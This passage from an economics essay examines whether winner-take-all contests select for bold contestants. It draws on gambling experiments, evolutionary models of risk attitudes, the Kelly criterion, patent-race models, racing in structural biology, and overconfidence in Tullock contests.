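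These results assume that gambles cost nothing and that contestants can choose any fair gamble, which few real contestants can. They only partly support the third premise of the selection claim, that boldness can outweigh ability. Gambling lets weak contestants win far more often than they otherwise would, and when there are many of them, one of them will usually win. But strong contestants can gamble too, and each is still more likely to win than any weak contestant.

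### Experiments on risk-taking

In laboratory experiments, people mostly respond to these incentives as the theory predicts. Nieken and Sliwka had subjects play their two-person contest and found that most choices agreed quite well with the predictions. *Winning ways* describes an experiment in which participants could change the distribution of their performance in any way that kept the average the same. They chose gambles with a small chance of a very high result when the prizes were concentrated at the top, and gambles with a small chance of a very low result when the prize schedule flattened out towards the top.

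Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, ran investment experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Underperforming professionals took more risk when they were paid by rank, and also when they merely saw a ranking, so wanting to avoid a low rank was enough to encourage them to gamble. Students responded only to rank-based pay.

People also gamble in contests where gambling reduces their chances of winning. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) had 192 students at the University of Stavanger in Norway play 15 rounds of a game in groups of two or four. Everyone began each round with 100 tokens and could bet any number of them on a lottery with a 20% chance of success. A successful bet paid four times the stake, or ten times in one version. The student with the most tokens at the end of the round won a cash prize,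 and the computer broke ties at random.

The best strategy was to bet nothing. If the other three members of a group all bet, a student who abstains wins whenever all three lose, which happens 51% of the time. The three bettors share the other 49%, or about 16% each. If nobody else bets, a student has a 25% chance of winning by abstaining and a 20% chance by betting. Because betting makes the prize less likely, abstaining is best for cautious and adventurous students alike.

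| Version | Average bet | Students' bets that were zero | Students' bets that were 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of two | 17.8 | 63% | 6% |
| Groups of four | 36.7 | 28% | 12% |
| Groups of four who learned the winner's total | 50.5 | 20% | 30% |
| The same, with the lottery paying ten times the stake | 52.1 | 18% | 25% |

In the first round, about nine in ten students in the versions with feedback made a bet. Confusion about the goal does not seem to be the reason. Students trying to collect tokens rather than win the prize should have bet much more when the lottery paid ten times the stake, but the average bet barely changed. Students bet more after a round in which the winner had finished with a high total. That feedback was misleading because it showed them successful bets but not failed ones.

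Eriksen and Kvaløy think people may have learned from stories and proverbs that nobody wins without taking risks, and may apply this rule where it is wrong. The contest in their experiment favoured caution, yet many of the winners must have been gamblers. In a group of three bettors and one abstainer, one of the three wins almost half the rounds, even though each bettor has less than a third of the abstainer's chance of winning.

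### Temperament when the rules reward gambling

A contestant's attitude to risk does not affect how much they gamble if only the prize is still at stake. Once contestants have spent their effort, they either win the prize or do not, so anyone who wants it should choose the strategy most likely to win. The trailing contestant who can raise their chance from 16% to 40% by gambling should do so even if they hate risk, because the gamble makes losing less likely. In a Tullock contest, by contrast, staking more money raises a contestant's chance of winning but leaves them poorer if they lose.

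Contestants who take different risks need not have different temperaments. Klunover (2026), in *Endogenous technology choice in contests*, considers identical, risk-neutral players in a Tullock contest. Before choosing their efforts, they choose between an old technology with a certain return on effort and a new one with an uncertain return that is the same on average. In equilibrium, some players adopt the new technology and others keep the old one. The adopters have the same preferences and abilities as the other players, even though an observer might call them bold.

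Jacober and Santos-Pinto (2025) show in *Less Risk, More Effort* that overconfident players, who overrate their own ability, may choose less risky strategies than rational players and may then work harder. A contestant who wrongly believes they are ahead has the same reason to play safe as one who is ahead.

If the rules make everyone gamble, winning is little evidence of temperament. Suppose ten equally able contestants, five bold and five cautious, have results that follow normal distributions. If all ten double the standard deviation of their results because only first place pays, the winner is bold half the time. If only the bold five do so, one of them wins about 78% of the time. The second premise of the selection claim, that the bold win more often than equally able rivals, therefore holds only if cautious contestants have some reason to refuse gambles that would improve their chances.

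One such reason is danger beyond the contest itself. A losing engineer at Rainhill missed out on £500, but a pilot who took off too early for the Orteig Prize could die. If a gamble raised the chance of winning from 16% to 31% but added a 10% chance of a fatal crash, a cautious pilot could sensibly decline it while a bolder one accepted. Such contests can select for risk tolerance if enough of the bolder contestants survive to win.

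## Which attitudes to risk survive repeated contests

Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, found that whether a long series of contests leaves only the bold depends on how many contestants compete at once. Economists have long supposed that winner-take-all games such as patent races would have this effect if bold contestants tend to win, and winners prosper while losers disappear.

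### Inherited gambles

In Dekel and Scotchmer's model, each player has a type that determines which gamble they always choose. In every generation, a very large population splits at random into groups of m players. Each player draws a result from their gamble, and the player with the highest result in the group wins. The winner has m offspring, all of the winner's type, and the losers have none. Offspring may inherit the type through their genes or by copying their parents.

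Take a safe type that always scores 1, and a type whose gamble pays 0 with a chance of 1/3 and 3/2 with a chance of 2/3. Both average 1. When they meet in pairs, the gambler wins two times in three. If gamblers make up a share s of one generation, their share of the next is

s² + 2s(1 − s) × 2/3 = s + s(1 − s)/3

where s² is the share of pairs with two gamblers and 2s(1 − s) the share with one of each type. The gamblers' share therefore always grows. Starting from 1%, it passes 50% after 16 generations and 99% after 28.

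More risk is not always better, however. A long shot that pays 1/4 with a chance of 2/3 and 5/2 with a chance of 1/3 also averages 1, and its results vary more. In paired contests, its players lose to safe players two times in three, so the safe type takes over. But they beat players of the 0-or-3/2 gamble five times in nine, so the three types form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

Larger groups help long-shot players. In a group with k long-shot players and at least one safe player, a long-shot player wins unless all k score 1/4, so their combined chance of winning is 1 − (2/3)ᵏ. A lone long-shot player wins a third of the time whatever the group's size, which is more than an equal share once the group has more than three players. To take over completely, long-shot players must also do well when they are common. A lone safe player among long-shot players wins only if all the others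 score 1/4.

| Group size | Fair share | Lone long-shot player's chance | Lone safe player's chance | Surviving type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 67% | Safe |
| 3 | 33% | 33% | 44% | Safe |
| 4 | 25% | 33% | 30% | Both |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 19.8% | Long shot |
| 10 | 10% | 33% | 2.6% | Long shot |

In groups of four, each type gets more than its proportional share when it is rare, so neither dies out. According to the model's equations, the population settles at about 72% long-shot players.

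### Tail dominance

Dekel and Scotchmer generalise this result with a condition they call tail dominance. Let F(x) and G(x) be the probabilities that two gambles give a score of x or less. F tail dominates G if F(x) is strictly smaller than G(x) at some threshold and never greater above it. This means F gives the better chance of a very high score. In a large group the winning score almost always lies above the threshold, so a gamble's outcomes below it hardly matter. If one type's gamble tail dominates all the others, that type takes over once the groups are large enough.

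When two gambles have the same average and one is a noisier version of the other, the noisier one tail dominates. But a very bad bet can also tail dominate. A gamble that pays 3 with a 1% chance, and otherwise nothing, averages only 0.03, yet it tail dominates a sure 1. By the same calculation as before, its players take over in groups of 645 or more, and 99% of the resulting population then achieves nothing in any given generation. A gamble that pays between 0 and 1 is also risky, but its players die out because it can never beat a sure 1.

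The result is weaker when the whole population plays a single contest and one winner produces the entire next generation. Dekel and Scotchmer let each child switch type with a small probability, since otherwise the first contest would permanently determine the population's type. Suppose that type F scores 1 or 2 with equal chances and type G scores 0 or 2 with equal chances. F is better, and it tail dominates G. In groups of four, nobody scores 2 in one group out of 16, and F players beat G players in those groups, so F slowly takes over. In a single contest among 1,000 players, somebody almost certainly scores 2, and a random draw among the top scorers decides the winner. A lone G player in a population of Fs is then about as likely to win as a lone F player in a population of Gs, so each type prevails about half the time. F reliably prevails only if it can reach scores that G cannot.

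The model assumes that types can't change their gambles. The previous section gave a reason to doubt this, since a cautious contestant who wants the prize should gamble whenever gambling makes winning more likely. Dekel and Scotchmer suggest that human males may have inherited a taste for risk from ancestors who competed for mates, and they note that fewer than one in ten male elephant seals in one sample ever bred. They call the evidence for this inheritance indirect at best. They also cite a model by Karl Wärneryd in which contestants spend resources to win, as in a Tullock contest. Many attitudes to risk can survive there because the rivals use up the prize in competing for it. In the unusual case where only one survives, it is the one closest to risk neutrality.

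### Ruin over repeated rounds

The fourth premise of the selection claim is that the reckless survive to the end of the contest. Survival is hardly an issue in Dekel and Scotchmer's model, because a player who scores 0 has no fewer offspring than one who narrowly loses.

Suppose bold contestants face a 10% risk of elimination in every round, through bankruptcy or a fatal crash, and cautious contestants face a 1% risk. After ten rounds, about 35% of the bold (0.9¹⁰) and 90% of the cautious remain. If the groups started at equal size, the cautious now outnumber the bold by 2.6 to 1, so each bold survivor must be 2.6 times as likely to win as each cautious one for the two groups to have equal chances of supplying the winner. After one round, each bold survivor would need to be only 1.1 times as likely to win.

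A long contest can favor the bold, because any advantage they have in each round compounds, as does their higher risk of ruin. Suppose that 90% of bold contestants and 99% of cautious ones avoid ruin in each round, and that they must also reach a fixed standard to continue. If the bold who avoid ruin reach the standard 60% of the time and the cautious 50%, then 54% of the bold and 49.5% of the cautious get through each round. Starting from equal numbers, there are 2.4 times as many bold contestants as cautious ones after ten rounds. If the bold reach the standard only 52% of the time, there are 0.57 times as many. The two groups survive at the same rate when the bold reach it 55% of the time.

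### Growth in the long run

The best-known argument for limiting risk comes from gambling. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considers a gambler who can repeatedly bet at even money with a better than even chance of winning. If q is the chance of winning and the gambler always bets a fraction f of their money, the long-run growth rate is

q log(1 + f) + (1 − q) log(1 − f)

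This is highest when f = 2q − 1, so a gambler who wins 60% of the time should bet 20%. The table shows what happens to $100 over 100 such bets. The typical result is the median, which comes from 60 wins and 40 losses.

| Fraction bet each time | Average final wealth | Typical final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $724 | $450 |
| 20% | $5,050 | $749 |
| 50% | $1.4 million | $3 |
| 100% | $8.3 billion | $0 |

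Someone who bets half their money each time typically loses money even though every bet is favourable, because a 50% gain followed by a 50% loss turns $100 into $75. The average is high only because a few gamblers become very rich. Kelly shows that someone who always bets the best fraction of their money will, with probability one, eventually overtake anyone who always bets a different fraction, and stay ahead. A long series of bets therefore favours moderate risk over betting too much or too little.

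Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, found that natural selection produces less aversion to risks that strike individuals separately than to risks they share. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, give a simple derivation. If each member of a large type has either one or three offspring, with equal chances and independent luck, the type doubles every generation and so grows fourfold in two. If all members have the same luck, the type triples in good generations and stays the same size in bad ones, so it grows only threefold over one good and one bad generation. With separate risks, the growth rate is the logarithm of the average number of offspring. With shared risks, it is the average of the logarithm, which is lower.

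The same distinction applies to the contestants who face a 10% risk of ruin. If five of them face it separately, there is an 88% chance that at least one is still there after ten rounds. If they have all made the same bet, so that one bad event ruins them all, the chance is only 35%. (A disaster that also struck the cautious would leave the balance between the two types unchanged.)

If every member of a type faces the same risk of being wiped out at once, the type eventually dies out, however small the risk. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) illustrates this with Theodore Bergstrom's model of squirrels. Squirrels that gather enough nuts for a long winter survive the gathering half the time. Those that gather enough only for a short winter survive it three times in four, but the first long winter kills them all. If one winter in 100 is long, the most successful type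 is one whose members each have a 3% chance of preparing for a long winter. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2021) similarly finds that a population grows fastest in the long run when its members differ in their attitudes to risk.

*On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (Robatto and Szentes, 2017) seems to contradict Robson's result. In its model, where the population grows continuously, shared fluctuations in the growth rate do not affect what evolution selects. Robson and Samuelson explain that the two results use different comparisons. A type that alternates between tripling and standing still grows by 73% per generation on average. It grows more slowly than a type that steadily doubles, which has the same average number of offspring, but as fast as a type that grows steadily at the average of the two continuous growth rates.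 Under either comparison, a type that goes extinct cannot recover.

Separate risks can also eliminate a type if it has few members. In *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013) simulated populations in which each agent inherited a probability χ and gambled once in its life, receiving 1/χ with probability χ and nothing otherwise. Every gamble therefore paid 1 on average. An agent's expected number of offspring depended on its payoff, with no prize for the highest one. Without selection, χ should have averaged 0.5. In populations of 100 it rose to 0.69 after 950 generations, so safer gambles had spread. Populations of 10,000 showed no clear preference. Safer gambles also spread in a population of 16,384 divided into groups of 128, even when agents moved between groups. A rare type with a risky gamble may have no winners in its first few generations and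 die out. For this reason, Tal and Tran (2020) argue in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* that biological models should take account of volatility and a limited time horizon as well as long-run growth.

### When one final contest decides everything

Kelly assumes that the betting never stops. He concedes that if it ends after a set number of bets, the best fraction to bet depends on how much the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. In a winner-take-all contest, coming second may be worth no more than being broke.

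Good bets still matter in a short contest. Bell and Cover (1988), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, consider two equally rich investors who each want only to finish ahead after one round. Suppose both start with $100 and bet on the same event, which has a 60% chance of happening. An investor who bets Kelly's 20% ends with $120 or $80. A rival who bets everything ends with $200 or nothing, and so finishes ahead 60% of the time. Bell and Cover's solution is to first exchange the $100 for a random amount between $0 and $200, which is a fair gamble, and then bet 20% of that amount. The rival now finishes ahead only if the bet succeeds and the random amount was below $167, which happens 60% × 5/6 = 50% of the time. No other strategy gives the rival a better chance.

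An investor who starts behind a rival must take more risk to finish ahead. When no favourable bets are available, Bell and Cover's solution for an investor with half the rival's wealth carries a 50% chance of losing everything and only a 25% chance of winning. For investors who instead want a larger share of the pair's combined wealth, *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion* (Lo, Orr and Zhang, 2018) finds that if the richer one takes slightly more risk than the Kelly criterion recommends, the poorer one should take slightly less.

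With many contestants, which attitude to risk wins depends on how long the contest lasts. Suppose 1,000 people always bet all their money and another 1,000 always bet 20% of it. Each starts with $100 and makes a separate series of even-money bets, with a 60% chance of winning each one. The richest person at the end wins a prize.

| Number of bets | Share of all-in bettors who still have money | Chance that an all-in bettor is the richest |
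|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 3.6% |
| 30 | 0.00002% | 0.02% |

After ten bets, about six of the all-in bettors are likely to have $102,400 each, while nobody who bets 20% each time can have more than $619. After 30 bets, the all-in bettors are almost certainly all broke. A larger field makes it more likely that someone survives a long contest, and with a million all-in bettors, at least one would almost certainly survive 20 bets. All the bettors here face the same odds, so survival is not a sign of skill, though it might be in a real contest.

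The fourth premise therefore holds when the contest is short relative to the number of reckless entrants. Even then, the winner may not be bold by temperament, because a valuable enough prize gives cautious people a reason to bet everything too. The Orteig Prize was a short contest because its winner had to survive only one crossing, whereas an airmail pilot had to survive every flight of the winter.

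## Patent races and the race to be first

In a patent race, where only the first inventor is paid, firms choose how much to spend and, often, how much risk to take. The risk is usually in the timing, since an untried method may produce the invention much sooner or much later than an established one.

### Spending to be first

The standard model comes from Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*. Research spending gives a firm a chance of making the discovery at each moment, and past failures neither raise nor lower that chance, so nobody can pull ahead before the race ends. Loury's firms commit all their money at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, assume instead that each firm spends a steady amount until somebody makes the discovery. A firm's expected profit is then

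(Vh − x) / (a + h + r) − F

where V is the value of the patent, x is the firm's spending per year, r is the interest rate and F is the cost of entering. The firm makes discoveries at a rate h, which rises with x, and its rivals at a combined rate a. A rate of 0.2 a year means an average wait of five years for a firm searching alone.

The firm's chance of being first is h / (a + h), as in a Tullock contest with h as effective effort. A firm's attitude to risk therefore affects its chances only by changing how much it spends.

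Suppose the patent is worth $100 million, the interest rate is 5% and entry is free. A firm that spends $1 million a year makes discoveries at a rate of 0.1 a year and must spend four times as much to double that rate. Lee and Wilde's model then gives the following results.

| Firms | Yearly spending per firm | Average wait for the discovery | Combined profit | Combined profit if the firms cooperated |
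|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.2 million | 5.6 years | $64 million | $64 million |
| 2 | $12.1 million | 1.4 years | $61 million | $73 million |
| 4 | $18.6 million | 0.6 years | $55 million | $80 million |

Four cooperating firms would spend only $1 million a year each. When they race, each firm also spends to take the patent from the others, which benefits society only by bringing the discovery sooner. Dasgupta and Maskin reach the same conclusion about overspending with a different model in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987). They point out that if one firm is already likely to do very well, society gains little from a rival's spending, but the rival may still gain a lot.

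How extra rivals affect each firm's spending depends on when firms pay. In Lee and Wilde's model, more rivals make each firm spend more. Loury assumes that firms commit their money at the start. In that case, going from two firms to four in this example lowers what each commits from about $12 million to $9 million, because the money is less likely to earn anything. According to Lee and Wilde's summary, Loury still found that competition attracts more firms than society needs if research has increasing returns at first.

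All of this assumes the patent is worth as much to its owner as the invention is to society. If owners capture only a small part of the benefit, a single firm will spend too little, and racing may bring spending closer to the right amount.

### Choosing a method

In a race, only early finishes count. Suppose a firm uses a reliable method that always takes 10 months, while each of its three rivals uses a new method that is equally likely to take 5 or 15 months, independently of the others. All four firms take 10 months on average, but the first firm wins only if all three rivals are late, which has a 12.5% chance (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2). If it switched to the new method, with ties broken at random, its chance would double to 25%, an equal share among the four firms.

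The switch does nothing for the public, because the first of the four firms finishes after 5.6 months on average whichever method this firm uses. The firm therefore gains entirely at its rivals' expense. With only one rival, it would have no reason to switch, since the reliable method would win half the time.

Racing can even delay the discovery. Suzuki (2010), in *Competitive Problem Solving and the Optimal Prize Schemes*, studies two contestants who each choose between a safe method that takes a known time and a risky one whose duration is uncertain. For example, two laboratories might each need 12 months with the safe method, while the risky method has a 55% chance of taking 5 months and otherwise takes 25. A laboratory does better with the risky method whatever its rival chooses. It wins 55% of the time instead of 50% if the rival uses the safe method, and 50% instead of 45% if the rival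 uses the risky one. Both therefore choose the risky method, and the first solution arrives after about nine months on average, compared with about eight if only one of them had chosen it.

In Suzuki's model, contestants differ in how quickly they could finish with a safe method, and each knows only their own speed. The fast ones use the safe method, and the slow ones gamble on an untested one. Suzuki gives the race to sequence the human genome as an example. The US National Institutes of Health used an established method, while the company Celera Genomics tried one of unknown effectiveness. A contestant who wins with an untested method may therefore have chosen it because they were slow, not because they liked risk. Suzuki finds that an organiser can reduce excessive gambling by also offering a prize for second place.

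### Whether races produce too much risk

Society benefits from some risk-taking in research because it can use the best result and ignore the failures. Economists disagree about whether firms in a race take more risk than this benefit justifies.

Dasgupta and Maskin argue that competing firms often choose riskier research projects than is best for society. In their example, two firms each have a project whose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. One firm can switch to a project whose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 3 and 6. The firm with the better invention earns its quality in millions of dollars, and the other earns nothing. Switching raises the first firm's expected earnings by $0.28 million, from $2.33 million to $2.61 million, but raises the expected value of the better invention by only $0.22 million. The other $0.06 million comes out of the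 rival's expected earnings, because the rival's best results no longer guarantee a win. If the riskier project cost an extra $0.25 million, the firm would still choose it, even though society would lose.

For this result, very good outcomes must not be too rare. If f(x) is the probability density of quality x, Dasgupta and Maskin's condition is

1 + (x/f)(df/dx) > 0

So when quality doubles, the density must fall by less than half. If outstanding inventions are much rarer than that, their proof does not apply, though firms may still take too much risk. They also assume that the number of firms is fixed, that the winner receives the full social value of the invention, and that firms are risk-neutral. The excess risk in their model therefore comes from the prize rather than the firms' temperament.

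De Meza and Klette (1986), in *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, consider the date of an invention instead of the invention's quality. They find that if early and late dates are distributed symmetrically, a winner-take-all race is at least as risky as society would want. This result contradicted an earlier paper by Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz.

Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, concludes that firms take too little risk. He attributes this to the gap between what research is worth to a firm and what it is worth to society. Suppose a firm can choose between a certain invention worth $10 million both to itself and to society, and a 20% chance of a breakthrough worth $100 million to society, of which the firm would collect $30 million. Trying for the breakthrough is worth $20 million to society on average but only $6 million to the firm, so the firm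 does better with the certain invention even though society does better with the attempt. Whether firms in a given industry take too much or too little risk therefore depends partly on how much of a breakthrough's value its inventor can keep, which Dasgupta and Maskin set aside by assumption.

Dasgupta and Maskin also find that competing firms choose projects that are too similar. Suppose method A works 60% of the time and method B, independently, 40% of the time. If both firms use A, it either works for both or fails for both, and each firm wins 30% of the time. A firm that switched to B would win 28% of the time, so both stay with A. Society would be better off if one firm tried B, because the chance that at least one method works would rise from 60% to 76%.

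### Races with several stages

Most research takes several steps, so one firm can be visibly ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that even a tiny head start can then end the competition. If the follower can never overtake, the leader only has to match the follower's pace to win, so the follower has no hope of recovering its costs and drops out. Competition survives if the follower can leapfrog the leader, for instance through a lucky breakthrough at an early stage, or if firms cannot see exactly how much their rivals are investing.

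Harris and Vickers (1985) analyse a similar model in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* and find that the winner often behaves as if there were no rival. Who wins depends on factors such as how much each player values the prize, how patient they are and how efficiently they make progress. Patience and ability help a player win such a race more than a taste for gambling does.

When progress is partly a matter of luck, followers may keep going but make less effort. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, find that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap narrows. A simpler example helps explain why. Two equal firms compete for a patent worth $100 million, which goes to the first to make two breakthroughs, and a Tullock contest decides who makes each one. If the firms have one breakthrough each, both spend $25 million on the last,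 which leaves each with an average profit of $25 million. A firm that leads by one breakthrough therefore stands to gain $75 million by making the next, because it would get the $100 million patent instead of a deciding round worth $25 million. The follower stands to gain only the $25 million. The leader spends about $14 million on that round and the follower about $5 million, so the leader wins it three times in four.

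The firm that makes the first breakthrough wins the patent 87.5% of the time. If the follower did not reduce its effort and each later round were a coin toss, the figure would be 75%. Early luck can therefore decide a race between firms identical in ability and temperament.

People may not give up as easily as these models imply. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, leaders did not invest more than followers who were slightly behind, and competition did not weaken as the gap widened. Tied competitors did invest more near the end of the race, but this may only be because people generally invest more as they make progress.

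Firms that are behind can also choose risky projects, for the same reason as the trailing contestants discussed earlier. In *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, Cabral (2003) gives conditions under which the leader in a race without a fixed end chooses a safe technology and the laggard chooses a risky one. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* finds the same tendency in a two-stage race.

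Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, find that patient firms play safe when they are far enough ahead and gamble when they are far enough behind. Under a further condition, both firms also gamble when neither is far ahead, so the eventual winner and loser have both taken risks. An earlier version, *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*, adds that one firm then quickly becomes dominant. For example, two evenly matched firms whose price war leaves them with little profit might both prefer an even chance of dominating the market.

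A follower may even choose a worse project in order to differ from the leader. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, points out that a follower who takes the leader's path tends to succeed or fail when the leader does, and so stays behind. Take methods A and B again, and suppose that each success moves a firm forward one step. If a leader who is one step ahead uses A, a follower who also uses A never catches up. A follower who uses B draws level 16% of the time and falls two steps behind 36% of the time. B is therefore the follower's only way to catch up, although it widens the lead on average.

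A leading firm may copy its follower, as the leading crew in a yacht race may. Rtischev's *Risk-Bearing in a Winner-Take-All Contest* describes a model by Debra Aron and Edward Lazear in which a firm that is behind in one market abandons that market to develop a substitute product. The leader responds by pursuing the same risky substitute.

### Haste in structural biology

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and they compete to publish first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this field to measure how competition affects the speed and quality of research. Scientists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. It records dates, and it scores each structure for precision, fit to the experimental data and implausible bond angles. Hill and Stein count two teams as racing if they solved the same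 or nearly the same protein and the losing team had already deposited its structure when the archive released the winner's.

This measure does not count rivals who gave up early or rivals whom a team merely feared. Hill and Stein therefore also estimated each protein's potential, or how often other scientists would probably cite its structure. They based these estimates on facts scientists could know beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th.

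High-potential proteins were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams completed their structures about two and a half months (11%) faster, and the quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The timing starts after a team has collected its X-ray data, so it leaves out the often slow work of growing crystals.

Difficulty seems to explain little of the difference in quality between important proteins and others, since adjusting for the size of the molecule reduced it by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to map many proteins and publish only about a fifth of their structures. These groups spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins, and the quality of their work fell much less. Using them as the benchmark for work without a race, Hill and Stein attribute a drop in quality of 0.4 standard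 deviations to competition. They consider this estimate conservative, since the groups may care a little about being first.

Races can cause this much haste even when the losers are rewarded too. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that winners of these races receive more attention but that losers are only 2.6% less likely to publish. Later teams eventually make up about three-quarters of the lost quality, but they usually have to repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

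To test whether the work was poor because careless scientists are drawn to the most important proteins, Hill and Stein compared high- and low-potential projects led by the same scientist. The difference in quality was still about 0.5 standard deviations, so most of it remains when the lead scientist is the same. The difference in speed was smaller and no longer statistically significant. These comparisons show that scientists do worse work on contested projects, but they do not test whether the less careful team in a given race tends to win it.

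Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. They asked each to imagine a project with promising early results, and randomly told some that a rival was probably working on it and others that a rival was unlikely. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and planned slightly fewer checks. Because the groups were random, differences in temperament are unlikely to explain the six-month gap. A wider survey of more than 8,000 researchers found that scientists in every field tested would also hurry if they expected a rival.

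## When overconfidence helps a contestant win and when it hurts

Most of the models discussed so far assume that contestants know their own ability. Overconfident contestants overestimate theirs, and whether this helps them win depends on what they misjudge. Those who underestimate the cost of effort work harder than a rational rival. Those who overestimate what their effort achieves may think they are already well ahead and put in less of it.

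### Misjudging the cost of effort

Take a Tullock contest between two equally able, risk-neutral players. If a player's chance of winning is p, staking 1% more raises it by p(1 − p) percentage points. A rational player therefore keeps adding to the stake x until

x = Rp(1 − p)

where R is the prize. At even odds each player stakes a quarter of the prize, or $22.50 if the prize is $90.

*Overconfidence can improve an agent's relative and absolute performance in contests* (Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst, 2011) models a contest in which one player believes that effort costs only a fraction γ of what it really does. If the prize is R and this player wins with probability p, the player increases spending x₁ until γx₁ = Rp(1 − p), while the rational rival increases spending x₂ until x₂ = Rp(1 − p). The right-hand side is the same for both because one player's chance of winning is the other's chance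 of losing. The overconfident player therefore spends 1/γ times as much as the rival and wins with probability 1/(1 + γ). A player who thinks effort costs half what it really does (γ = 1/2) spends twice as much as the rival and wins two times in three. For a prize of $90, the overconfident player spends $40 and the rival spends $20.

This player wins more often but makes less money. A two-thirds chance of winning $90, less the $40 stake, gives an average profit of $20, compared with $22.50 if both players were rational. The rival earns even less, averaging $10. Soldà (2021), in *Why Overconfidence Creates an Inefficient Equilibrium*, suggests that this difference between relative and absolute results may explain how overconfidence can both help and hurt, since people competing for status care about their rank and will sometimes accept a worse absolute result to improve it.

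Ludwig and colleagues find that moderate overconfidence can give an advantage in absolute terms too. In the simple version here, that happens only if the overconfident player is also the abler one. Suppose a unit of effort costs the abler player 75 cents and the rival $1. If the abler player judges their cost correctly, they make $29.40 on average. If they believe it is only 50 cents, they work harder, the rival cuts their stake from $22 to $20, and the abler player makes $30 on average.

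Overrating the prize has the same effect as underrating the cost of effort. Someone who thinks the prize is worth twice its true value puts in the same effort as someone who thinks effort costs half as much as it does. *Are Overconfident Players More Likely to Win Tournaments and Contests?* (Santos-Pinto, 2021) reports Ando's (2004) finding that players who overrate the prize's value to themselves always work harder, but those who underrate its value to their rival may work less.

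### Misjudging what effort achieves

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, think that these are uncommon mistakes. In their view, politicians, entrepreneurs and managers usually know what the prize is worth and how much work it takes, but overrate their own chances. They therefore assume that an overconfident player believes each unit of their effort counts λ times as much as it does. Such a player thinks their chance of winning is

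q = λx₁ / (λx₁ + x₂)

and stops when x₁ = Rq(1 − q). The rational rival still stops when x₂ = Rp(1 − p), where p is the overconfident player's true chance. Dividing one equation by the other, and using the fact that x₁/x₂ = p/(1 − p), gives

p² = q(1 − q)

The right-hand side is at most one quarter, so p is at most one half. For example, a player who expects to win 80% of the time wins only 40% of the time.

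Suppose one player thinks their effort counts double, and s is the ratio of their effort to the rival's, x₁/x₂. Their actual chance of winning is p = s/(1 + s), but they believe it is q = 2s/(1 + 2s). The equation becomes 4s³ + 2s² − 3s − 2 = 0, and its positive solution is s ≈ 0.916. For a prize of $90, the overconfident player stakes $20.60 and the rival stakes $22.50. The overconfident player expects to win 65% of the time but wins 48%. A player who thinks their effort counts tenfold expects to win 85% of the time but wins 36%.

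This kind of confidence discourages effort because the chance of winning a Tullock contest depends only on the ratio of the players' efforts. Trying 1% harder raises a player's effective effort by 1%, however much each unit of effort counts. Overrating one's effort therefore doesn't make trying harder seem more rewarding, and it makes the contest look less close than it is. Santos-Pinto proves that in a wide range of two-player Tullock contests, an overconfident player is always less likely to win than an equally able rational rival.

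### Larger fields

With more than two contestants, this kind of overconfidence can help a contestant win. In a field of five equals, a rational contestant expects to win 20% of the time. One who expects to win 40% of the time has more reason to try hard, because extra effort raises the chance of winning most when that chance is close to one half.

The gain from extra effort depends on q(1 − q), which is the same for a chance of 20% as for one of 80%. When all n contestants stake the same amount, a rational one sees a chance of 1/n and an overconfident one sees λ/(λ + n − 1). The overconfident contestant therefore has more to gain from extra effort as long as

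λ/(λ + n − 1) < 1 − 1/n, which simplifies to λ < (n − 1)²

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove that, with three or more contestants, overconfident contestants work harder than rational ones only if their bias is below this threshold. The threshold is 4 with three contestants, 16 with five and 81 with ten. For two players the formula gives 1, so any overconfidence makes a player try less hard. The table shows how often, in their model, one overconfident contestant beats a field of equally able, rational rivals.

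| Contestants | Fair share | Chance if they think their effort counts double | Chance if they think it counts tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 48% | 36% |
| 3 | 33% | 36% | 27% |
| 5 | 20% | 30% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 27% | 21% |

In a field of five, a contestant who thinks their effort is twice as effective as it is wins 30% of the time, while each rival wins 17%. These figures support the second premise of the selection claim, that bold contestants win more often than equally able rivals, when a contest has several entrants.

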